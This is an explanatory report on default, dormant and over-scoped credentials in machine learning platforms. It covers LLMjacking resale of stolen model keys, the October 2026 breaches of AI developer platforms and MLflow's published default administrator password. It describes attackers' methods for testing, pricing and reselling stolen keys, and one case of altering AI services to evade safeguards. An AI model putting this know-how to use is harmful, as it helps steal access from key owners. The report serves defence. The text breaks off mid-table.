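# Default, dormant and cloud credentials as weak points in machine learning platforms

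## Accounts, keys and roles in a machine learning platform

A machine learning platform is the set of connected services an organisation uses to train, track, store and serve its models. People log in to these services, and the services log in to one another. Each login requires a credential, which is a password, key, token or certificate that proves the identity of the person or service. An attacker can look for a flaw in the software and write an exploit, which is input that makes a program do something its makers never intended. The attacker can also find a working credential and log in with it.

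Attackers very commonly log in with valid credentials. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) reviews a year of reported attacks on cloud services, and in every case where intruders got past the outer edge of a victim's environment, they used valid accounts. The company's analysts chose their cases by hand, so the finding gives no rate for break-ins in general. Three weaknesses make this method easier: some credentials are the same in every copy of a product, some belong to forgotten accounts, and some give far more access than their task requires.

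### One small platform

At a hypothetical company of a dozen people that forecasts bread sales for each shop in a bakery chain, the data scientist, Ines, uses a notebook server, which lets her type code into a web page and run it on a remote machine. The most common software for this is Jupyter. Anyone who can open the page can run any code on the machine, so Jupyter requires a login token by default. Ines can type the token into a form or include it in the web address, but anyone who gets a copy of that address also gets the token.

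Her training runs record their settings and scores in an experiment tracker so that she can compare them later. The company keeps the sales figures and finished models in a storage bucket, an online folder that it rents from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Training happens on a GPU cluster, a group of machines with graphics processors, and the open-source program Ray divides the work among them. The company also pays per use for a hosted model API, which gives it access to a language model run by another firm. A small program sends the model the shop managers' notes, such as "road closed on Tuesday", and gets back tidy data for the forecast.

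Only two people use all this, Ines and the administrator, Tom. Most of the traffic comes from machine identities, which are accounts for software.

| Who or what connects | To what | Credential | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Notebook server | Login token | Until someone replaces it |
| Ines and Tom | Experiment tracker | Username and password | Until someone changes the password |
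| Notebook server | Storage bucket | Temporary credential from a role | Minutes to hours |
| Ines's training code | GPU cluster | Shared cluster token | Until someone replaces it |
| Monthly retraining job | Bucket and tracker | Its own access key and password | Until someone disables them |
| Nightly sales import | Storage bucket | Access key of Marek, an engineer who has left | Until someone disables it |
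| Note-reading program | Hosted model API | API key | Until someone disables it |

In Ray, every machine in the cluster and every client outside it must hold the same cluster token. The token shows only that its holder belongs to the group, so Tom cannot tell from it whether Ines or another holder started a job.

### From a request to a permission

Suppose Ines runs a line of code that reads last week's sales from the bucket. AWS makes two checks, authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who is asking. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as proving possession and control of something tied to the account, such as a password. Authorisation is the decision to grant or refuse access. On AWS, written policies determine which actions an identity may perform, on which resources and under what conditions, and a request that no policy allows fails. (A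 file that the owner has shared with the public needs no credential.) In every break-in of this type, it matters that authentication shows only that the request carried the right secret. The system infers from this that Ines sent it, so anyone else who holds the secret passes the same check.

NIST uses "credential" only for the record that ties an identity to its password or key, while AWS and most security writers use it for the password or key itself.

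Marek's access key is long-lived, meaning that it has no expiry date, and a thief can use it until somebody disables it. The notebook server instead has permission to take on a role, a set of permissions that a person or program assumes for a limited time. Many cloud providers offer service accounts for software, but according to MITRE's *Create Account*, AWS has no such concept and lets machines assume roles directly. (MITRE is an American non-profit that keeps public catalogues of attacks and software flaws.) When the server assumes its role, it receives a temporary credential. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, the credential lasts from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS no longer recognises it. Nobody has to store a key on the machine, because it can fetch new credentials as needed, on AWS from the cloud metadata service. However, every application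 on the machine can use these credentials, so an intruder who can run code there can too.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works, but an attacker can still use it before it expires. According to Recorded Future, in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, North Korean attackers took AWS keys and a session token from the computer of a developer at one of the exchange's suppliers. They used the token from their own machines within the twelve hours it was valid. Multi-factor authentication did not stop them because the developer had already completed it when the session began.

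A stolen credential's permissions determine what an attacker can do with it. Under the rule of least privilege, an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. The notebook server's role, for example, allows it only to read the sales folder and write to the models folder. The one AWS identity that cannot follow this rule is the root user, which owns the account and has full access. AWS provides no way to restrict the root user from within a standalone account. Only a company that groups several accounts into an "organisation" can set outer limits on the root users of its member accounts. For this reason, AWS advises customers not to use the root user for everyday work.

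### Default, dormant and over-scoped

A **default credential** comes with a product and is the same, or predictable, in every installation, so outsiders know it in advance. If the bakery company's tracker arrived with an administrator password that appears in its manual, and Tom never changed it, anyone who can reach the login page and read the manual can get in. MITRE's *CWE-1392*, an entry in its catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that makers use defaults to simplify manufacturing, or installation for the customer. Some defaults never appear on a login screen. One product on MITRE's list, a package for displaying data, uses a default secret key whenever the administrator sets none. MITRE rates two remedies as highly effective: giving each installation a different value and forcing a change during setup. It gives only a moderate rating to the usual practice of relying on the administrator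 to change the password.

A **dormant account or key** still works, but its owner no longer uses or remembers it. Even if its password is long and random, the account is a weak point because nobody needs or watches it, so a stranger can log in unnoticed.

An **over-scoped credential** has more permissions than its task requires. MITRE describes the corresponding software flaw as operating at a privilege level above the minimum required, which can worsen the consequences of other weaknesses. A credential can have a strong secret and an attentive owner and still be over-scoped, and the excess permissions cause no visible trouble until someone steals it. For example, Ines would notice no difference in her daily work if the notebook server's role could read and delete every bucket the company owns.

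One account can have a default password, be dormant and have excessive permissions. For example, the tracker's built-in administrator account still has its original password, and Tom has not used it since the day of installation. Changing the password would fix only the first fault, leaving a forgotten account with full permissions. To deal with the remaining risk, Tom would have to delete the account or cut its permissions.

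### Where the definitions are hard to apply

The monthly retraining job runs on the first of each month, and its account is idle in between. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of safeguards, tells organisations to delete or disable accounts after 45 days of inactivity, a limit the monthly job doesn't reach. The equivalent safeguard in an older edition, *16.9*, recommended a threshold of one month, which could have shut the account down just before its next run. A quarterly job would exceed both limits. The retraining account isn't dormant, because Ines needs it and would notice if the forecasts stopped improving. Idle days are a useful sign because a script can count them, but they don't show whether anyone still needs the account.

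Marek's key is the reverse case. The import uses it every night, so no inactivity rule will flag it, but Marek has left and nobody else remembers that the key exists. It still counts as dormant, though this stretches the everyday word, because the definition depends on the owner and no one is watching this key. Marek may also have a copy at home. The key is over-scoped too, since it carries an engineer's permissions and the import only has to write to one folder. The situation is common enough that OWASP, a foundation known for its rankings of software risks, included "Improper Offboarding" in its 2025 list for machine identities, which the newsletter Resilient Cyber summarises. Tom has to give the import its own identity before he deletes the key, or the forecasts will stop.

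Then there are services with no password at all. Until late 2025 open-source Ray enforced no login on its dashboard, as Saglam explained in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025), so anyone who could reach it over the network could interact with the cluster. Ray had no default credential, because it had no credential. The fault is missing authentication, a separate weakness with a separate cure. (On Kubernetes, software that runs programs in isolated containers across many machines, Ray can now use a random token that its setup software creates.)

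Even so, what an intruder can do after getting in this way often depends on the permissions of a machine identity. In 2020 Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* described an attack on tens of clusters that ran Kubeflow, a set of machine learning tools for Kubernetes. Kubeflow's dashboard is reachable only from inside the cluster by default, but Microsoft believed that some users had opened it to the internet for convenience. Each notebook server had a service account that could, also by default, start new containers in its section of the cluster, and the attacker used this permission to run cryptocurrency miners. A notebook that only analyses data does not need to start containers, so for that use the account was over-scoped.

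### Why a valid login is hard to notice

An exploit often leaves something odd behind, such as a malformed request, a crash or an unfamiliar program. When a thief logs in with Ines's password, the tracker records the same kind of line as when she logs in herself. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that intruders may avoid malware to make themselves harder to detect. The entry lists four aims for using valid accounts: getting in, staying in, gaining more privileges and evading defences. (MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026 split the last of these into two categories, "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment".) It also covers dormant accounts, such as those of people who have left and are no longer there to notice strange activity.

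MITRE divides the entry into default, domain, local and cloud accounts. These types are based on where an account comes from, so they only partly match the three weaknesses. *Valid Accounts: Default Accounts* (2020) includes the AWS root user and the service account that Kubernetes creates automatically. Both are built in, but neither has a secret that outsiders know beforehand, so an account can be "default" in MITRE's sense without having a default credential. *Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts* (2020) covers over-scoped permissions, including badly configured roles that let an intruder act outside an account's intended scope. MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems has its own *Valid Accounts* entry, in which the credentials include API keys and the possible gains include write access to a model's files.

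Recorded Future found that behaviour is often the only sign of an intruder. For example, one user may appear in two distant places at once, or an account may call services it has never used before. A burst of failed requests right after a login can mean that somebody is testing what the account may do. Such signs are harder to interpret on a machine learning platform, where Ines may have good reason to download a whole dataset or start twenty GPU machines at midnight. Software behaves more regularly, so a nightly import that suddenly lists every bucket should stand out if somebody is looking. However, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes machine identities as often overprivileged and under-monitored.

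The standard defence for people, a second factor such as a code on a phone, does not suit a program that runs unattended. In a 2025 extortion case that Recorded Future describes, attackers found a non-human account with the highest administrator role in the victim's Microsoft cloud and no second factor. They reset its password and took it over.

Because nobody should be using default or dormant accounts, defenders who know these accounts exist can watch for logins to them. MITRE suggests an alert whenever a built-in account such as Windows' "Administrator" logs in outside installation or maintenance, and the same idea works for an account that is used after a year of inactivity.

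### What is unusual about these platforms

Any company can have forgotten accounts and overly broad permissions, but machine learning work readily produces them and makes them more damaging. Someone may set up an experiment tracker and two keys in an afternoon to try an idea, then drop the idea by Friday and leave the tracker running and the keys active. Several common tools were developed on private networks, where a login seemed unnecessary. Ray's developers still assume a safe network and trusted code, and tell customers to enforce security outside the cluster. Training needs data, often all of it, so it is easier to grant a notebook or training job access to a whole bucket than to work out which folders it will read. The computing power is also worth stealing in itself. In 2020, attackers who targeted Kubeflow wanted graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. More recently, Recorded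 Future has seen growing interest in victims' language models, which a thief can run at the owner's expense or resell to others.

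## The October 2026 break-ins at AI platforms and the resale of model access

The bakery company's note-reading program sends an API key with each shop manager's note it passes to the hosted language model, and the provider charges the key's account. Anyone else who has the key can send requests too, and the bakery company will pay for them. Security firms use the term LLMjacking for running language models with stolen credentials at the victim's expense, often to resell the access. In October 2026 intruders broke into about a dozen companies that store keys and other secrets for their customers, and thieves tested some of the stolen keys within half an hour.

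### Why thieves want model access

Stolen model access is easier to sell than a stolen customer database, because developers already pay for model access by the request. It can also bring in money faster than secretly mining cryptocurrency on a victim's machines, because a thief can use up a great deal of it in a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, described the year's cases in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

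A thief can sell the access far below its cost. David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that one resale service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that a service selling at that price pushed almost $1 million in model costs onto one victim. A seller would need nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in that much. The thieves probably earn far less than their victims lose, but they can still profit because they pay for almost none of what they sell.

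Attackers can gain access to AI models with a stolen credential that has nothing to do with AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never switched on a model service, and the attackers used stolen cloud keys to switch one on. One of these services was Bedrock, which lets AWS customers call models from many makers. If a credential like Marek's old access key at the bakery company has permission to start new services, a thief could use it to run the most expensive models on AWS.

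### Checking, pricing and selling a key

The attackers in Mandiant's cases most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, such as the keys of cloud users and service accounts, or GitHub access tokens, which give access to a developer's private code. One group collected companies' model keys from public code on GitHub. In a November 2025 AWS intrusion, the attackers found working keys in public storage buckets, according to the cloud security firm Sysdig.

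A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 set up a page that posed as a portal for joining a group of model users. The page sent visitors to the real service's website and had them copy their active access token and paste it into the portal. As in the Bybit theft, the token let UNC6993 in without a password or a second factor.

Some stolen keys no longer work, and others work but can't reach a model, so thieves sort them by sending very small requests. The group that searched GitHub asked for an answer one token long (here a token is a fragment of a word, the unit in which providers charge), and the victim's detection tools missed these tests. A post by O RLY CYBER (2026), which summarises research from the monitoring company Datadog, says that tools for testing AWS keys confirm that a key is live, list the models it can reach in different regions and send a prompt with the answer capped at four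 tokens. Some also look up the remaining credits to judge how much the account is worth.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google has begun to see criminals specialise, with some breaking in and others selling the stolen access through gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers". Subscribers set their software to send requests to the gateway's address instead of the provider's. The gateway takes a stolen key from its pool, forwards the request to the real provider, returns the answer and records the subscriber's usage. If a victim disables one key, the operator can switch to another. The provider receives a valid key from an address that hides the subscriber. Some subscribers do not know that the access is stolen.

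One attacker made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 per second. Another used a method that the Google report calls "burn and rotate". According to Sugue, this attacker created service accounts inside the victim's cloud, used each one briefly and deleted it, while watching the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed. Disabling one of these accounts does little to stop an attacker who still has permission to create more.

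### How the trade grew

Sysdig first described LLMjacking in May 2024. Its article, reposted by Malware News as *LLMjacking*, includes two findings that anticipate the later trade in model access. The attackers had a script that checked credentials against ten AI services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Bedrock. Sysdig also found traces of a reverse proxy, a server that passes on requests from many people, in this case through the hijacked accounts. Sysdig tentatively took the proxy as a sign of a financial motive, but thought the attackers might also have wanted to extract the models' training data.

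At first the attackers used only models that their victims had already switched on. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*, drawing on Sysdig's later findings, reported that by the summer of 2024 they were switching models on themselves. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July 2024. Its first article estimated that an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, and it raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day once attackers moved to the most expensive models. These are estimates of possible costs, whereas responders observed the charges of $100,000 a day in the Google report.

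In December 2024 Microsoft sued the then unnamed members of a network it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the network collected custom credentials leaked in public places, used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own, and altered the services to produce content the safeguards normally block. Microsoft says the network then resold the access with instructions for making such content, including fake intimate images of celebrities. It sorted the members into those who built the tools, those who supplied them and those who used them. Such resale harms the owner of a stolen key beyond the bill, because the provider's logs tie whatever the buyers produce to the owner's account.

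A year later, a similar chain appeared at a larger scale. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, in a campaign that the firm Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The count covers attempts on decoys and doesn't measure the number of victims. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three connected actors who found, tested and sold access to AI systems. A marketplace on Telegram and Discord offered access to models from more than thirty providers. Many of the targets, including servers that connect models to tools and data, were open to anyone on the internet because they lacked authentication, so attackers didn't need to steal a key.

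Sysdig, Pillar Security, Fortinet, Wiz and Mandiant all sell protection against these attacks, and Sysdig has promoted the subject with the line "LLMjacking is the new cryptomining". Their estimates of possible losses deserve more caution than their logs and clients' bills, although outsiders can't check the bills either because the clients are anonymous. Google now expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over secret cryptocurrency mining. It also has a product to sell, but the October events fit that forecast.

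### One administrator key

A case from September 2026 shows how few steps an attacker needs. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*, reported it on 4 September, and Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reprints the full account by FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet. A long-lived AWS access key with administrator permissions had leaked. The intruder did three things with it:

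1. They created a new IAM user in the victim's account.
2. They subscribed that user to one or more models through AWS Marketplace, where AWS customers buy other companies' products.
3. They ran the models, and the victim's account paid.

AWS carried out every step because the key's permissions allowed it. The new user also gave the intruder a second way in, so the owner could not have ended the intrusion just by disabling the leaked key. (In similar attacks, the intruder usually also creates a Bedrock API key, a separate credential that works only for AWS's model service.)

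Fortinet doesn't say who owned the key or what it was for, so outsiders can't tell whether it was dormant, but very few tasks need full administrator permissions. If the key had only been able to write to one folder, like the one for the bakery company's nightly import, the attack would have failed at the first step. Fortinet uses the case to show how fast such attacks have become, but its account gives no times or sums of money.

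Google tells organisations to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident, but Fortinet advises acting on the first use of Bedrock in an account only when there is a second sign, such as a new identity or an unfamiliar address, because first use means little by itself. Google's rule works if somebody knows which activations the company has authorised. That is easy for the bakery company, which runs no models on AWS and could forbid the service, but hard for a large firm where any team may start an experiment.

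### Twelve platforms in four weeks

The October intruders targeted companies that hold keys for many customers, whereas the attackers in the earlier cases took a key from its owner. Fireworks AI runs open models for other firms, Lightning AI provides tools for building and training models, Railway and Zeabur host customers' programs, and OpenCode makes a coding assistant. Customers often have to give such services keys to other services. They usually store these keys as environment variables, named settings that a program reads when it starts, to keep them out of the code. One break-in at a platform can therefore yield the keys of many organisations.

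In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, written for the cloud security firm Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine such incidents by 30 October and added three in the next few days. The table gives the incidents' dates and the causes the companies had suggested by then.

| Platform | Date | Cause put forward by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Brev (Nvidia) | 4–20 October | None |
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Credential access |
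| Andromeda | 9 October | None listed; it speaks of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Credential access |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Credential access |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | A "legacy system" |
| Railway | 20 October | Privilege escalation in its build infrastructure (a preliminary view) |
| Warp | 23 October | A dependency on an outside vendor (a suggestion) |
| CommandCode | 28 October | None listed |
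| Chainstack | 29–31 October | None |
| Northflank | 30 October | None listed |
| Trigger.dev | 1 November | An "exploit", not described |

Only Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blame credentials, and the term "credential access" does not explain how the intruders obtained them. Zeabur has published a full write-up and is closing down because of the incident. Lightning had earlier been a victim of a supply chain attack, in which criminals slip malicious code into software that others install. Read and McCarthy mention this earlier attack but do not claim that the October intruders used anything stolen in it.

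The other explanations are harder to classify. The "legacy system" at OpenCode could be a forgotten server with a forgotten account, which would make this a clear case of a dormant credential, but it could just as well be old software with a known flaw. Railway believes that the intruders first got in through privilege escalation, which means using existing permissions to obtain greater ones. They must therefore have had some permissions already, and it is unclear where those came from. The technical head of Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for developers, wrote in *Security Disclosure* that the company had "blocked the exploit" (Allam, 2026). The word "exploit" suggests a software flaw, but the notice doesn't describe one. It does confirm that the attacker reached some customers' environment variables.

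In all the public reports that Read and McCarthy reviewed, the intruders searched for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. How they got in is less clear, and the two researchers found no single flaw or shared supplier behind the incidents. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of an "agent swarm", in which many AI agents work on an attack at once. This might help to explain how so many companies were breached so quickly.

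OpenCode and CommandCode also named distillation as the motive for the break-ins. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which can cheaply copy some of a strong model's abilities. As victims, however, they can see what the intruders took more clearly than why. Fireworks' investigators instead found evidence of a known criminal group that steals for money. Both accounts can be true, since somebody who wants millions of answers for distillation would be a good customer for a reseller of stolen access, and Read and McCarthy list distillation among the sources of demand. The motive in any particular case is still a guess.

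### What Fireworks found out later

Fireworks' account has changed considerably since October. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported that an intruder had used internal Fireworks credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, obtaining API keys and tokens that customers had stored there. Evaluation jobs test how well a model performs and may need keys to other services while they run. At that time Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

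On 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks disclosed that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and unfinished model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, also reports a second break-in. On 23 October attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day an intruder went through that provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there that exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that tens of thousands of files were involved, in some cases including customer data. Bloomberg's story appears in Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its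 Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company revoked or replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, withdrew surplus high-level permissions and blocked the attackers from creating new credentials. The withdrawal of surplus permissions in November implies that some accounts had more than they needed in October. The stolen credentials may have been among them, but the withdrawal does not prove it, because companies tend to tighten all access after a break-in.

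According to the same bulletin, Fireworks by default keeps no record of the requests customers send to its models or of the answers, and has no evidence that any of these leaked. The intruders reached data that this default doesn't cover: keys stored for an evaluation job, uploaded datasets and invoices, which have to stay on file for the service to work.

### From the theft to 800,000 calls

Wiz followed two stolen keys that belonged to different enterprises. Before October, most of the traffic on both keys came from the infrastructure of one of the platforms in the table, so Wiz attributes the theft to that platform's breach. Wiz does not name the platform or the enterprises.

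The first unauthorised use of each key came within 30 minutes of the reported theft. It was a single model call from a residential internet address, part of a one-minute sweep that tested the keys of several organisations. The tester's request to Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but a request to the cheaper Opus 5.5 succeeded. For the next few days, each key was used for 14 to 120 calls a day. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, which suggests that one automated job was checking that both still worked.

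One of the stolen keys showed no activity for four days. Then calls came from dozens of IP addresses, one call for each model in the catalogue, including those of Amazon, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Every model responded except Fable. A few hours later, a script at a residential IP address checked the account's usage limits, and the bulk traffic began 22 seconds after that. Over thirty hours, the thief made roughly 800,000 calls to Bedrock, of which about 90% succeeded. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models. The traffic stopped when somebody dealt with the key.

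Several limits on the key would have reduced the damage. The key gave access to models from many makers, though the platform probably needed only a few of them. It also allowed AWS to send each call to whichever region had capacity. The thief routed all the calls this way, so AWS rejected only about 6% of them for exceeding rate limits. With access to a single region, the thief would have reached those limits much sooner. Restricting where calls could come from would have helped most. Legitimate calls came from the platform's own machines, so a rule that accepted the key only from those machines would have blocked the thief's first test, which came from a residential address. Thieves presumably have little interest in a key that fails its test.

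A thirty-minute test is too short for a person to react to, but most of the cost came after the four quiet days that followed. An owner who had disabled the key on the second or third day would have lost only the price of a few hundred short calls. To do so, the owner would have needed to know that the key had been stolen from the platform.

Other reports of harm come from social media and are less certain. OpenCode users posted bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars for model use that was not theirs. Someone also alleged that about $371,000 in cryptocurrency was stolen using keys the owner had stored in Railway.

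### Uber, Cursor and Notion

Three large companies have traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. David compares their public statements and notes that none confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. What the vendor held differed between the incidents, so different measures would have helped.

Uber had built a cloud environment for the vendor to work in. On 7 October an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data stored there, without triggering Uber's alerts. The vendor told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connections the same day. A rule restricting source addresses might have helped, but only if the attacker was working from outside the vendor's systems. An intruder inside those systems has both the right credentials and the right address, so the customer can only limit what the credentials give access to. For Uber, that depends on whether the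 vendor needed driver's licence data at all, and if so, whether it needed all of it at once.

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing traces of coding agents. These traces are records of what the agents read, wrote and ran. Some included credentials that nobody had removed, and these led to the next step of the attack. For about eleven hours on 29 October, Cursor's extension marketplace served a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anyone who installed it in that period may have run the attacker's code. The key may have been properly scoped to open only that bucket. Least privilege limits which files a key can open, but not how someone can use the passwords inside them. Cursor needed to remove the credentials from the traces before sharing them.

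Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had sent chat transcripts to Fireworks. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that the company used Fireworks to classify conversations for a feature that shows customers how they use AI, and to run open models inside its product. The incident affected under 1% of workspaces, and for the vast majority of those, the transcripts were not labelled with who wrote them. Because the transcripts could still contain credentials, Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or API keys they had typed into its AI during the period. Those customers may never have heard of Fireworks, and a list of Notion's vendor keys would not have included their passwords.

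Notion's timeline also shows how slowly the facts can reach a customer. Fireworks first notified it on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the second break-in, and that notice concerned what turned out to be artificial test data. Even so, Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks a day later, but the attackers already had the transcripts. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all. Two days later it confirmed which data, and Notion wrote to its customers on 9 November.

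### Who should limit and revoke a vendor's key

When a customer issues a key to a vendor, the customer decides what the key can access. Only the customer, or the provider that runs the customer's account, can disable it. The vendor stores the key and is likely to be the first to learn of a theft, but the thief's copy still works if the vendor deletes its own.

Revoking exposed keys is usually left to the customer. After the hosting company Vercel suffered a breach in April 2026, it advised its customers to review their environment variables and replace any that contained secrets, as iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* reported. AI Stats, a Vercel customer that relays other people's requests to models, replaced its own internal secrets. Its *Security Notice* (2026) recommended that its customers replace theirs too, since it had not replaced the keys they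 manage. A break-in at one company can therefore endanger keys that belong to its customers' customers, who hear about the danger only if each company in between passes the warning on.

Vendors should arguably do more. A customer such as the bakery company doesn't know which models a vendor's jobs call or which addresses they come from, so Tom can't write a narrow rule and will grant broad permissions because they work. The vendor has this information and could publish it. It could also refuse keys that give more access than its service needs, and report stolen keys straight to the cloud or model provider, which can disable them faster than customers who have to read an email first. But disabling a key without warning stops the customer's programs, and some customers would rather accept a day of risk than an outage. Customers could tell the vendor beforehand which keys to report at once.

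The case for making limits the customer's responsibility is stronger, because only the customer can set them before anything goes wrong. Thieves can test stolen credentials within half an hour, so limits already in place are more useful than any warning. The measures in the Google report include restricting each key by model and use, and setting spending caps and quotas. A spending cap blocks further requests once it is reached, while a budget alert only sends a message. At $100,000 a day, a victim loses over $4,000 for every hour that message goes unread.

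The bakery company's note-reader needs one small model and a few hundred short requests a day. If Tom restricts its key to that model and caps it at $5 a day, anyone who steals the key from a vendor can spend at most that much, and the company will notice when the cap stops its own notes from going through. A missing forecast is a nuisance, so Tom also needs a written list of which vendor holds which key, and he should have tried at least once to replace a key without breaking anything. A vendor that can take on a role in the customer's cloud doesn't need a long-lived key, though an intruder inside the vendor could still use the role until Tom withdraws it.

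## The built-in administrator password in MLflow

MLflow, a widely used open-source experiment tracker, came with a default administrator password until September 2026. Outsiders can look up a default password in the product's manual, whereas the October intruders had to steal a key. Unlike in the October cases, no break-in is known to have used this weakness.

The data company Databricks created MLflow and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020. The bakery company could use an MLflow server to track its experiments. The server also has a model registry, a catalogue of finished, numbered model versions from which other programs fetch the one they should run. NewReleases' *pypi mlflow 3.8.0rc0* records that a trial version of MLflow 3.8.0 added encrypted storage for the API keys of language model providers. MLflow's gateway uses such keys to forward requests, so Ines could call a model without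 holding a key herself.

### What the administrator can reach

According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, administrators have unrestricted access to all of this, even with an explicit "no permissions" entry. They can delete experiments, replace models, create users and make other users administrators. An intruder could therefore create a second way in, as in the September AWS case.

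An intruder with administrator access can use a provider's key without seeing it, by sending requests through the gateway at the key owner's expense. The intruder could also reach other machines through stored models. Some model formats contain code that runs when a program loads the model, so a doctored forecast model could run the intruder's code on any machine where the bakery company makes its forecasts. MLflow 3.18.0, released in November 2026, added a setting that lets operators refuse such code.

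### A login with a published password

MLflow's server requires no login unless the operator switches on a module called basic-auth. On its first start, the module creates an administrator account using the username and password in a configuration file, basic_auth.ini. In every copy of MLflow, these were "admin" and "password1234". The manual printed both and advised operators to change the password as soon as possible.

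MLflow servers had no login unless the operator turned on the authentication module, which came with an administrator password published in the manual. An outsider who had read the manual could get into either kind of server about as easily. The published password may still do more harm than having no login, because an operator who sees a login page may feel safe opening the server to the internet. An operator who knows there is no login has a good reason to keep the server on a private network.

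A login with a secret password does offer some protection. GitLab's advisory database describes a flaw in MLflow versions before 3.11.0 that could leak the server's own cloud keys. Attackers could exploit it without an account unless the login was on, and even then an account with few permissions was enough.

The default account can also become dormant. MLflow keeps its user accounts in a database, so they work again if an operator turns the authentication module off and later turns it back on. An administrator account created during a short trial could become active again a year later with its original password.

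### The fix that fixed something else

Peter Girnus found MLflow's built-in password for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend that reports flaws to software makers. According to its advisory, *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), the programme reported the flaw to MLflow on 14 October 2025 and published the advisory on 19 February 2026. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-2635 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

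The advisory reports that MLflow had corrected the flaw and links to pull request 19260, a proposed change to MLflow's code. But MLflow's notes for version 3.8.0 list that request as "Fix artifact path traversal vector". Path traversal is a way to reach files outside the folder that a program shares, which is a different problem from a default password, so the advisory probably links to the wrong change.

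Several databases repeated the claim. GCVE's *GHSA-GQ3W-7JJ3-X7GR* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-421* (2026) both listed the trial version of 3.8.0 as the fixed one. Tenable's *MLflow < 3.8.0 Authentication Bypass (ZDI-26-111)* (2026), a check for the company's vulnerability scanner, recommended upgrading to 3.8.0 or later. Snyk's *Use of Default Credentials Affecting mlflow package* (2026), however, listed every version from 2.3.2 onwards as vulnerable and said no release contained a fix yet.

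Snyk was right that the password was still there. In late April 2026, Sreejith Gopinath analysed MLflow's source code, found the same two lines and reported them along with eight other findings. According to Gopinath (2026), in *MLflow shipped admin:password1234 as default creds*, he heard nothing for ten days and then wrote to Databricks. The maintainers closed all nine reports that evening. They addressed the password report by adding a warning that appears when the server starts. Gopinath dates the warning to version 3.12.0, but NewReleases' *github mlflow/mlflow v3.13.0* lists it under the next version. The password was still in the manual in June 2026.

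MLflow removed the password from the file in version 3.16.1, on 17 September 2026, eleven months after the flaw was first reported and seven months after it became public. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the project's entry, which cites the GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-2635. The databases had marked this flaw as fixed in 3.8.0.

### Which servers are still exposed

Upgrading probably doesn't protect a server whose administrator account already exists. MLflow reads the password from its configuration file only when it first creates the account, which then stays in the database with its existing password. An operator's own configuration file can also bring back the default password. An earlier page of MLflow's documentation on connecting a central database had a sample file with the default username and password, so anyone who copied the whole sample would still get that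 password on a new server.

Tenable's check reads only the version number that the server reports and never tries the password. The table compares the check's result with the likely state of six servers.

| MLflow server | Does the published password work? | Does Tenable's check flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7.0, password never changed | Yes | Yes |
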